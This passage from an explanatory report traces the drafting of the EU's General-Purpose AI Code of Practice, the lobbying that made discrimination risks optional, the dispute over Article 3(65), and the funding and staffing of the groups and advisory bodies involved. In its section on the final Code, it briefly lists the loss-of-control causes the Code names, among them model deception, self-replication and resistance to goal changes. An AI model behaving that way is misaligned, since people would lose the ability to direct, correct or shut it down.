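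The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since looked for partners on broader terms. In October 2023 it published a joint letter on American policy with the youth organisation Encode Justice, whose title referred to both present harms and emerging threats. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI lists among its open letters for March 2026, warns of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions and calls for AI that protects dignity and liberty. DAIR had complained about concentrated power in its reply to the pause letter three years earlier.

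## 2024 to July 2025: the Code of Practice

The negotiators had left a Code of Practice to specify which "systemic risks" the developers of the most capable models had to assess, and how thoroughly. Rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups had mostly worked on different parts of the law during the negotiations, but now they had to work on the same text.

According to IAPP, the Commission promised companies that signed the voluntary Code less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that showed compliance another way. Under the drafts, following the Code would not be conclusive proof of compliance.

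People understood the word "systemic" differently from the start. The rights group Liberties replied to the consultation that preceded the drafting with *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), which described systemic risk mainly as a concentration of power. A few companies would control access to the technology and its profits, and would build their own values into models that everyone used. Society might also fail to adapt in time. The paper's section on systemic risk did not mention weapons or loss of control. Liberties wanted a model to count as having a significant impact even if that impact was confined to Estonia.

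### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office ran the process. Its consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants then joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it.

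Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists them by group. Those responsible for systemic risk were:

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
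|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was the best known. He had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. He also led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The report covers bias and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control. Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, some of whose researchers had signed the April 2023 brief on general-purpose models.

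The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, but the Commission received it only on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

### Separate workshops for the companies

Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) announced a meeting with the chairs for 23 October and explained that these companies were invited because the Code was addressed to them. They would attend workshops in each drafting round, in addition to the working groups. The Commission promised that all participants could read the minutes.

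In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation of how this worked. Their sources said the other participants never received the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* also names companies on a reported list of invitees, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American.

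About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and the large plenaries. They submitted questions through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said participants could react to a speaker only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

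Participants also had little time to comment. They had two weeks for the first draft and less than three for the third, which arrived nearly a month late and without notice. An organisation with one or two people working on the Code could hardly read the text, consult its members and write a reply in that time.

NGOs had asked for their own workshop from early on. They got one on 24 March 2025, six days before the deadline for comments on the last public draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

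Google also complained to the Commission, in January 2025, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the membership, but Google discussed the text directly with the people writing it, so it did not need many allies in the plenary.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was more generous than van der Geest. He thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society at all. But Risto Uuk of FLI told the investigators that the Commission's attempt to be friendly to innovation was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". At least some people in the catastrophic-risk groups therefore shared the rights groups' complaint about the process.

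Some organisations considered leaving, and Reporters Without Borders did leave. An NGO representative who stayed told the investigators that taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might drop further if nobody from civil society participated.

A separate complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and CEPS's paying corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups were taking the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

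Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Most of the consultants' tasks were organisational. They also summarised the written comments that went to the drafters, which was more sensitive, but the investigation does not identify any provision that the consultants changed.

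On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting closed. After the Code was published, several members of the Parliament asked why most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft when the Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to it.

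### The list of risks, draft by draft

A company can assess a model for almost any harm, so the Code had to specify where to start. Each draft listed risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic, along with a second group that had a weaker status.

The first draft of the Code had six compulsory risks. One was the automated use of models for AI research and development, which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, merged into a broader risk called "loss of human oversight". Large-scale illegal discrimination was a compulsory risk in both drafts, but *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) pointed out that it was no longer one by March 2025.

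| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control or oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale or harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
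| Privacy | Providers may add it | Providers must consider it | Optional |
| Child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Providers must consider them | Optional |
| Major accidents and critical infrastructure | Providers may add them | Providers must consider them | Optional |
| Democratic processes and the environment | Providers may add them | Providers must consider them | Optional |

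The March draft also had freedom of expression, financial stability, animal welfare and hateful or false content on its optional list.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe the second list of risks as having gone from "additional" to "optional". That is accurate for the change from December to March, but the November draft said only that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", which was no stricter than the March wording. Over the whole period, the rights groups' largest loss was discrimination, the only risk that moved from the compulsory list to the second one.

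The December draft explains how the chairs chose which risks to list. They started from the Act's definition, then considered whether each harm could happen faster than people could react, set off further harms, or be impossible to reverse, and whether a small group could cause enormous damage. An engineered pandemic easily meets all four tests. Discrimination usually builds up slowly, through decisions such as rejected applications, and a court can sometimes put it right. The chairs still kept it on the list in that draft, explaining that a biased model could pass illegal patterns on to many products.

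CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) sets out the practical consequences of a risk's place on the list. For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of severity, including one it would regard as unacceptable, and have a procedure for holding back a model if its safeguards were not good enough. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company itself had identified, so they had no obligation to ask why a company had not selected discrimination.

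CDT welcomed the outside assessments themselves, which the March draft had strengthened. The catastrophic-risk groups had been asking for them since before the Act, whose final text let companies do the testing alone. But the same draft made it harder for everyone else to check the results. In December the chairs had encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed, but in March they required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

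### Why discrimination became optional

Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers in which both companies told member states that discrimination belonged on the optional list. The two papers used identical wording, which suggests coordination.

The companies had leverage because a voluntary code without signatures would be worthless. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts. The political climate also favoured them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government later sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

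The third draft also softened the copyright chapter. A duty to investigate the legality of datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. One NGO representative told the investigators that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but had resisted the copyright provisions far more. The chairs were making concessions in several areas, including discrimination.

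Given the sequence of events, lobbying probably mattered, but the chairs gave their own reasons. They wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Those frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, but most omit discrimination, so a code modelled on them would omit it too. The chairs also thought that other laws dealt better with risks such as discrimination, and they made a legal argument about the meaning of "systemic risk".

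No published evidence shows that catastrophic-risk groups asked for the change, and two of them soon protested against it. The outcome looks like a victory for them over the digital-rights NGOs because the subjects they work on stayed on the compulsory list throughout.

### Two readings of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

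The chairs appear to have read these as separate conditions, all of which a risk has to meet. A harm to fundamental rights would then count only if it arose from what the most advanced models can do. Help with designing a pathogen meets that condition because weak models cannot give it, but bias seems not to, since weak models are also biased.

CDT argued that this adds a second hurdle that lawmakers had not intended. A model must already cross a threshold to enter the strict class, and its size and reach then make every flaw more serious, whether or not the flaw is new. CDT pointed to Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. It added that companies must report serious incidents, a term that includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, so it would be odd to let them ignore such harm until it happens.

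The Act's negotiators agreed with CDT. On 25 March 2025, the Parliament's lead negotiators from several parties and the former Spanish minister who had represented the Council wrote to Virkkunen. They accused the drafters of confusing which models belong in the strict class with which risks their developers must then assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in that class, but in the negotiators' view, its developer must assess all serious risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

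Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues' argument is strongest for a model that falls below the computing threshold but that the Commission adds to the class because it has many users. Their example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was probably below the threshold. The Commission could still designate R1 because so many people relied on it. Under the March draft, DeepSeek could then sign the Code and never examine the model for bias, even though the number of people exposed to that bias was part of the reason for the designation.

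The chairs' reading nevertheless fits the grammar better. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" govern the whole sentence, and the "or" that the critics rely on comes later and only separates two kinds of impact. The reference to fundamental rights still has a purpose under this reading, since a very persuasive model could manipulate voters in ways that weaker ones cannot. Recitals help a court interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and a court would give limited weight to what negotiators wrote after the law had passed. But it is hard to explain why lawmakers would name discrimination as an example of systemic risk and then define the term to exclude it. Both readings are defensible, and no court had chosen between them when the chairs were drafting.

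It was also unclear who should decide. In December the AI Office had noted that the definition must be the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code, and that the list might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines. The negotiators objected on similar grounds to a voluntary code that narrowed a law.

### A biased model under each reading

Suppose several hundred companies build products on one very capable model. Some use it to summarise job applications, and others sell it as an interview coach. The model tends to describe people who write in a particular dialect as less competent.

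On the chairs' reading, the developer asks whether this bias is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It finds the same bias in older and smaller models, concludes that the risk is not systemic and does not assess it further. The developer makes this judgement itself. Van der Geest asked about the other condition in the March draft, "But what is foreseeable?", and answered that the companies would decide.

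On CDT's reading, the developer asks whether harm to fundamental rights is foreseeable and whether it can spread through the products. The answer to both questions is yes here, so the developer has to measure the bias, decide how much would be unacceptable, reduce it, and let an outside assessor examine the result.

CDT also made an argument that works even on the chairs' terms. It cited research finding that larger language models could be more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understood it better. If that holds for other models, some discrimination does grow with capability, and a developer could not dismiss it by pointing to older systems.

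The chairs answered that the developer was the wrong party to deal with the problem, and that "other parts of the AI Act or other laws" would cover it. CDT went through those laws one by one. The company that sells the recruitment tool has high-risk duties, but it only has to manage risks that it can reduce through the design of its own system or by giving better information, and it cannot retrain someone else's model. The interview coach may not be high-risk, in which case those duties do not apply.

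The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, and regulators were still working out case by case when it applies to a model. The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and does not require such an assessment.

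CDT might have mentioned equality law, which forbids employers to discriminate, whatever software they use. But a rejected applicant would first have to find out that the software was biased, and the employer might not know either. The March draft required developers to document how they had looked for bias in their training data, but did not require them to tell the businesses that built on the model.

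The chairs' best practical defence is that discrimination is difficult to measure in a model with no particular use. The April 2023 brief had made a related point, warning against writing specific tests into the law. The rights groups could reply that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already published a classification of hazards for general-purpose models. Developers can use such a classification to see what to look for, but it does not establish how much bias is too much.

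### The letter to Virkkunen

Within days of the negotiators' letter, 16 organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen their own, titled *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, ECNL, CDT Europe and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as Pour Demain and The Future Society. The children's-rights group 5Rights and the European Writers' Council also signed.

The signatories asked for the compulsory list to include child sexual abuse images, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights. They did not ask the chairs to remove anything from it. The letter mentions loss of control only as an example of a risk the Code already includes, and the signatories thought that naming it without the others would mislead developers about their duties. A group that worried mainly about loss of control could therefore sign the letter without conceding anything.

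The signatories wanted responsibility to start with the developer, as in the joint letter of October 2022, which ECNL and The Future Society had also signed. They feared that the March draft would reverse this by letting a company decline to select a risk and then tell its customers that it owed them no information about that risk.

They also answered the chairs' point about existing practice. Of the safety frameworks the chairs cited, they found only one that made a serious attempt to deal with human rights and child abuse material. They took this as evidence that the frameworks fell short of the Act and were a poor model for the Code. They worried too that European standards bodies might copy the Code's omissions.

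The letter acknowledges that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and adds that there "has to be a limit to compromise". This fairly sympathetic criticism came from people who were still in the working groups. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four groups, was blunter. It called the optional status of rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and wanted the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to".

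EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC are not among the letter's 16 signatories, and neither are FLI and the Centre for Future Generations. The signatories say they are engaged in detailed argument across the Code, but the letter does not explain why others are missing, and neither do CDT's analysis or Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation. The signatories are a mix of NGOs, academics and a law office, so a group's absence is poor evidence that it disagreed.

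The letter shows that the 2022 alliance could still cooperate on a text about general-purpose models, even after two years of public argument about extinction. This time the request came from rights groups, and two catastrophic-risk groups supported it.

### What the final Code requires

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final Code on 10 July, a day after NGOs wrote to the Commission to oppose delaying the Act. The safety and security chapter still requires providers to assess the same four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and discrimination did not return to the list.

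The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. In 2019, the Commission's expert group dropped a red line against AI that people can no longer control. Six years later, the Code called for companies to test for loss of control and manage it as a risk, but did not ban such AI.

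The final Code restored some weight to fundamental-rights risks, which the March draft had presented as candidates that a company might consider. A signatory must now search for risks beyond the four the Code names. It starts with five types of harm taken from the Act's definition, one of which is harm to fundamental rights, with examples including discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The signatory must list possible risks and examine their characteristics, but it decides for itself which are systemic.

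But the chairs kept their reading of Article 3(65), so a risk that a company finds in its search still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. The developer of the model that marks down a dialect would have to put discrimination on its initial list and look into it, but could still conclude that the bias is not systemic. It would then have to describe the process to the AI Office, which can disagree.

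The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Companies must bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one that has already proved safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The effect of this requirement depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets those exceptions.

WITNESS, which had criticised the March draft for eroding human-rights protections, called the final version "more balanced" and welcomed its broader approach to systemic risk. It thought the text would make it harder for providers to ignore certain risks. But it regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for outside evaluation, and believed the Commission had put companies' interests before civil society's requests.

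Brando Benifei told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also joined Axel Voss and other MEPs in objecting to late changes that they believed had weakened public transparency and the rules on assessing and reducing risk. Voss wrote that the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act.

The catastrophic-risk groups had kept all their main subjects on the compulsory list, but safety advocates were not wholly satisfied. IAPP reports that during the drafting they had argued, like other parts of civil society, that the Code's writers deferred too much to technology companies. The groups still treated the Code as worth using. Pour Demain later worked for its strong implementation, and FLI's website on the Act published a guide, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which notes that the Commission and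 the member states' AI Board accepted the Code as adequate.

Industry was partly relieved and partly irritated. The trade association CCIA thought the safety chapter had become simpler but said the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. Benifei replied in effect that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse for not upholding the Code. He thought its credibility would depend on the AI Office, which then had few staff to check what companies wrote about their own models.

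## Money, staff and seats

The AI Office had few staff to check whether companies followed the Code, and the NGOs that wanted to monitor its work were short-staffed too. Money and staff may also help explain why the two sets of groups had chosen different subjects.

Fenner attributes the split among the Brussels groups to institutional, organisational and financial factors. Her explanation of why each group made a political issue of some subjects and not others draws on theories of how organisations frame problems and how interest groups choose strategies. Her abstract does not rank the three factors.

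The campaign documents Fenner analysed are good evidence of what a group asked for but weaker evidence of its reasons, since few organisations write that they chose a subject because a foundation would fund it. She claims only that the three factors can "theoretically" account for the split. The groups' finances, staff and history offer a way to check her explanation.

### The rights groups' funders

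In February 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which supported about 30 organisations with money from 14 foundations, asked its grantees about their finances. The fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) called the field "small and financially precarious". Even EDRi, which had recently turned 20, and AlgorithmWatch, which had recently turned five, had relatively small budgets. Many of the grantees expected to sharply reduce or stop their AI work if they did not get another grant.

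Two-thirds of them also received money directly from at least one of the foundations behind the fund. They relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding, which pays for salaries and rent and is not tied to a project. Some of these donors were reviewing their strategies at the time, which worried several grantees. Groups without enough core funding sometimes had to offer their staff short and insecure contracts.

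The survey was voluntary and the fund did not prescribe a format for the answers, so they cannot be added up to give a total budget for the field. The fund also raises money for these groups and had a reason to stress their needs. But that motive does not easily explain why only one grantee reported accepting corporate donations. Groups that do not accept them lose an obvious source of money for work on technology.

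The grantees named 41 philanthropic donors, few of which had a programme on AI. Most came to AI through democracy, human rights or social justice. A group approaching such a donor would have found it easier to justify a study of discrimination in welfare software than a test of whether language models help people make pathogens.

EU programmes were another possible source of funding, but a difficult one. One suitable call offered €16 million across five priorities, and the paperwork deterred some grantees from applying. Organisations known for their work on health, migration or the environment were more secure because they could draw on more donors, but the fund was not sure they would keep working on AI once its grants ended.

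The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *About Us* page. Over about six years, that is a little more than €2 million a year for the whole continent. In one round, described in the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, CDT Europe received €120,000. The consumer group ANEC received money to involve technologists in writing AI standards. The fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes another €2 million for 15 projects that test and use Europe's AI rules. Those projects involve 35 organisations, and no grant exceeds €200,000.

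Grants of this size pay for one or two people. The European Disability Forum, which had relied on digital-rights organisations for guidance, used its grant to hire a full-time AI policy officer and now contributes its own expertise. In Spain, the fund helped the transparency group Civio go to the Supreme Court over BOSCO, software that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity. Civio won the case.

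### Donors concerned with catastrophic risk

In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund also complained of "a flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism", which it said had helped to spread talk of existential risk. It gave the example of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published its pause letter three months earlier. The fund described FLI as "largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation" but gave no figures. It feared that policymakers would mistake FLI's position for the view of civil society as a whole and overlook groups that work with the people AI harms.

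The fund's point about representation was fair, since EDRi and BEUC represent large memberships and FLI does not. But people who made fortunes in technology have funded both sides. Luminate, one of the rights groups' three main donors, belongs to the philanthropic network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Luminate later gave $1 million to the fund itself (European AI & Society Fund, *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*).

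Open Philanthropy is among the best-known donors associated with effective altruism. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is funded largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Its largest identified grant for EU policy work went to Training for Good, which runs the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a seven-month programme for people starting careers in emerging technologies. Open Philanthropy recommended $461,069 for two cohorts and general running costs, and Good Ventures' *Training for Good* dates the award to January 2025.

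Open Philanthropy also supported a Spanish-language research group, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, for work in the EU and Latin America. Two larger grants funded work not specific to the EU. Open Philanthropy funded a project with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on policies to reduce existential risk from AI. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records general support for a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance.

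| Recipient | Amount | Award date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for Good | $461,069 | January 2025 | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and running costs |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | Not given | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
| Longview Philanthropy | €720,000 | Not given | Project with the OECD on existential risk |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | April 2025 | General support over two years |

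FLI gives money away as well as receiving it. Its $25 million programme, announced in 2021, aimed to reduce existential risk in general, so little can be inferred from it about spending in Brussels. FLI also pays for a newsletter on the AI Act that others can use, which appears every two weeks and had reached its 115th issue by November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered a consultation on assessing effects on fundamental rights as well as the safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

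The two individual grants that mention the EU add up to $571,069. The fund's €13.6 million is far larger, but it covers six years of grants from a pool of 20 foundations, so the two figures don't show that the rights groups are richer. An organisation with offices on two continents can also pay its Brussels staff out of general support that no grant page describes as European.

The rights groups' total is incomplete as well, because the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate also gave to them directly. Including donors' gifts to the fund as well as the grants they pay for would count the same money twice. One such gift is the $450,000 that the Ford Foundation approved in May 2025, to last until 2028.

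The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was due to receive about €10 million from one donor over two years, at 2025 exchange rates. That is roughly three-quarters of what the European fund had awarded to all its grantees since 2020. The grant makes AlgorithmWatch's complaint about the longtermists' outsized resources plausible for the field worldwide, but it does not show who had more to spend in Brussels.

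### Does the money explain the choice of issue?

Critics of these donors often treat three claims as one: that a donor pays for a view, that officials share it, and that decisions changed because of it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

Donors choose organisations by subject. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, covered projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a campaign against facial recognition would not qualify. The European AI & Society Fund wants to challenge harm that AI already causes, and would have little reason to pay for research on loss of control. Over several years, such choices affect which organisations grow and which subjects have full-time staff.

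The dates count against the claim that donors paid these organisations to change their minds. Access Now was comparing European AI strategies in 2018, two years before the fund existed. EDRi published its demand for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in 2020, the year the fund began. FLI worried about existential risk long before it opened a Brussels office. In these cases, donors seem to have found groups that already agreed with them. The published grant descriptions name subjects, but none requires the recipient to take a particular position on the AI Act.

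Money has had a more visible effect on who can take part. The European Disability Forum already knew that AI affects disabled people, but it could not contribute as an expert until it had someone to do the work. The grantees who expected to stop working on AI without further support were similarly dependent on funding.

Organisation also affects which issues each group works on. Many of EDRi's members work on police surveillance in their own countries, so its Brussels office could hardly have dropped facial recognition when attention shifted to language models. FLI's two-person EU team had to choose between issues, and it could contribute more on general-purpose AI, which few others were working on, than on biometrics, where more than a hundred organisations already had a joint position.

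The Commission's 2021 proposal had weak bans and no rules on models, which pushed the groups in the same directions. The law and the make-up of the organisations therefore explain the early choices at least as well as donors do, which is consistent with Fenner's naming of three kinds of factor. Donors better explain how both sets of groups could keep going for years afterwards.

### Who works in the AI Office's safety unit

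The claim that officials share a view rests mainly on the March 2026 commentary by Bertuzzi, who wrote that many people in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. He has covered the AI Act for years and may well be right, but he is a single source, his publication labelled the article as comment, and no independent count of these links has emerged. The Commission does not appear to have responded publicly to the claim.

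A link to effective altruism could mean a past job at an organisation with an effective altruist donor, a fellowship, a pledge to give money away, or attendance at a few conferences. The movement has no leader or spokesperson. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), one participant called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prominent in the movement's early days but now distances himself from it, so someone counting links would have to decide whether to include him.

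By the autumn of 2026, people were also using the effective altruism label as a political attack. ABC Color reported that a White House memo attacked effective altruism as "globalist" and sectarian, and that a slogan on US Defense Department accounts set it against Americanism. The American critics want fewer rules on AI, while European rights groups want different or stricter ones. The accusation could still be true, but its use by both groups is a good reason to ask for evidence about particular officials and decisions.

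Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity to deal with advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

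Müller had not asked about effective altruism, and the answer does not settle the matter, because a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist. The figures do show that Bertuzzi's claim is imprecise about number and seniority, since "many" people in a unit of 40 might mean ten or thirty, and they might be its managers or its newest recruits.

The unit struggled to hire staff at first. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from every member state. The Centre for Future Generations complained that after more than 100 days the Office still had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. It pointed out that the American institute had quickly hired Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, and that Yoshua Bengio was advising the British one.

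The centre openly lobbied over what kind of person the Office should hire, but for a long time it did not succeed. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported in May that the adviser's post was empty despite dozens of applications. The safety unit had no head throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, credited him with two decades of experience in digital policy.

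In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more people for enforcement (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all 38 were in addition to the number Virkkunen gave, the Office would have about 180 staff.

Links to effective altruism would not be surprising in such a unit, even if nobody had tried to place sympathisers there. The unit needs people who can test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and few people have that experience. Donors associated with effective altruism have paid for much of the research and training in the field, and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship adds to the supply of candidates for policy jobs. Shared assumptions are still a risk, because a unit recruited from one small field may overlook problems that other specialists would notice.

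### Seats on the advisory bodies

Article 67 of the AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum with a balance of commercial and non-commercial members, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 67*. The Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025 and then published no timetable. In April 2026 ECNL organised a letter of protest to the head of the AI Office, which Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces. The signatories include EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC (ECNL, 2026). EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) calls the forum the only formal mechanism for including civil society in the Act's implementation.

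The Commission appointed the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum on 1 June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and they first met on 19 June. By then they had missed much of the work they might have advised on. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) mentions the guidelines on high-risk systems and the AI omnibus.

The European Commission says it chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies have permanent seats. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the companies, along with the trade association DigitalEurope.

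ECNL, which has a seat, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits and objected that rights and public-interest groups had only a fifth of the places. The other 138 members include academics as well as people from business. Civil society had a smaller share of the 2018 expert group, six out of 50 by Breton's count, though the two counts use different categories. But a company can send a specialist to every subgroup more easily than an NGO with one person working on AI.

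Several of the non-profit members belong to the rights camp or are close to it. Open Future (2026) announced that Zuzanna Warso would represent it, and ALLAI (2026) named its president, Catelijne Muller, who had sat on the 2018 expert group. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) describes the network as the only Roma organisation the Commission selected.

The forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial members, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents the others. In 2025 Lázaro Cabrera was one of the main critics of the decision to make assessing discrimination risks optional in the Code, and she can now raise the issue as co-chair. At the same meeting, the AI Office asked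 members to discuss either AI agents or AI companions. BEUC had been worried about companion chatbots since 2023.

The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed them in a personal capacity, mostly from universities, and required them to declare their interests. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre for existential risk that Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, who helped to lead the drafting of the Code's rules on systemic risk, are also members.

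People with a background in catastrophic risk are therefore prominent on the panel, while rights groups have their most senior position in the forum. The panel's mandate partly explains this, since the Commission was looking for expertise in model evaluation, cyberattacks and computing power. The panel also includes the lawyer Michèle Finck and the philosopher of technology Judith Simon. Rights groups still have reason to care about the difference, because an expert on the panel can warn the AI Office about a particular model, while the forum's members write opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them.

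### Have these links changed decisions?

This claim has the least evidence. The most obvious case is the removal of discrimination from the Code's compulsory list in March 2025. Independent chairs wrote that list, not the AI Office's safety unit, and the known requests for the change came from Google and Microsoft. The chairs' backgrounds may have made weapons and loss of control seem more urgent to them, but they had the same backgrounds in December, when discrimination was still on the list.

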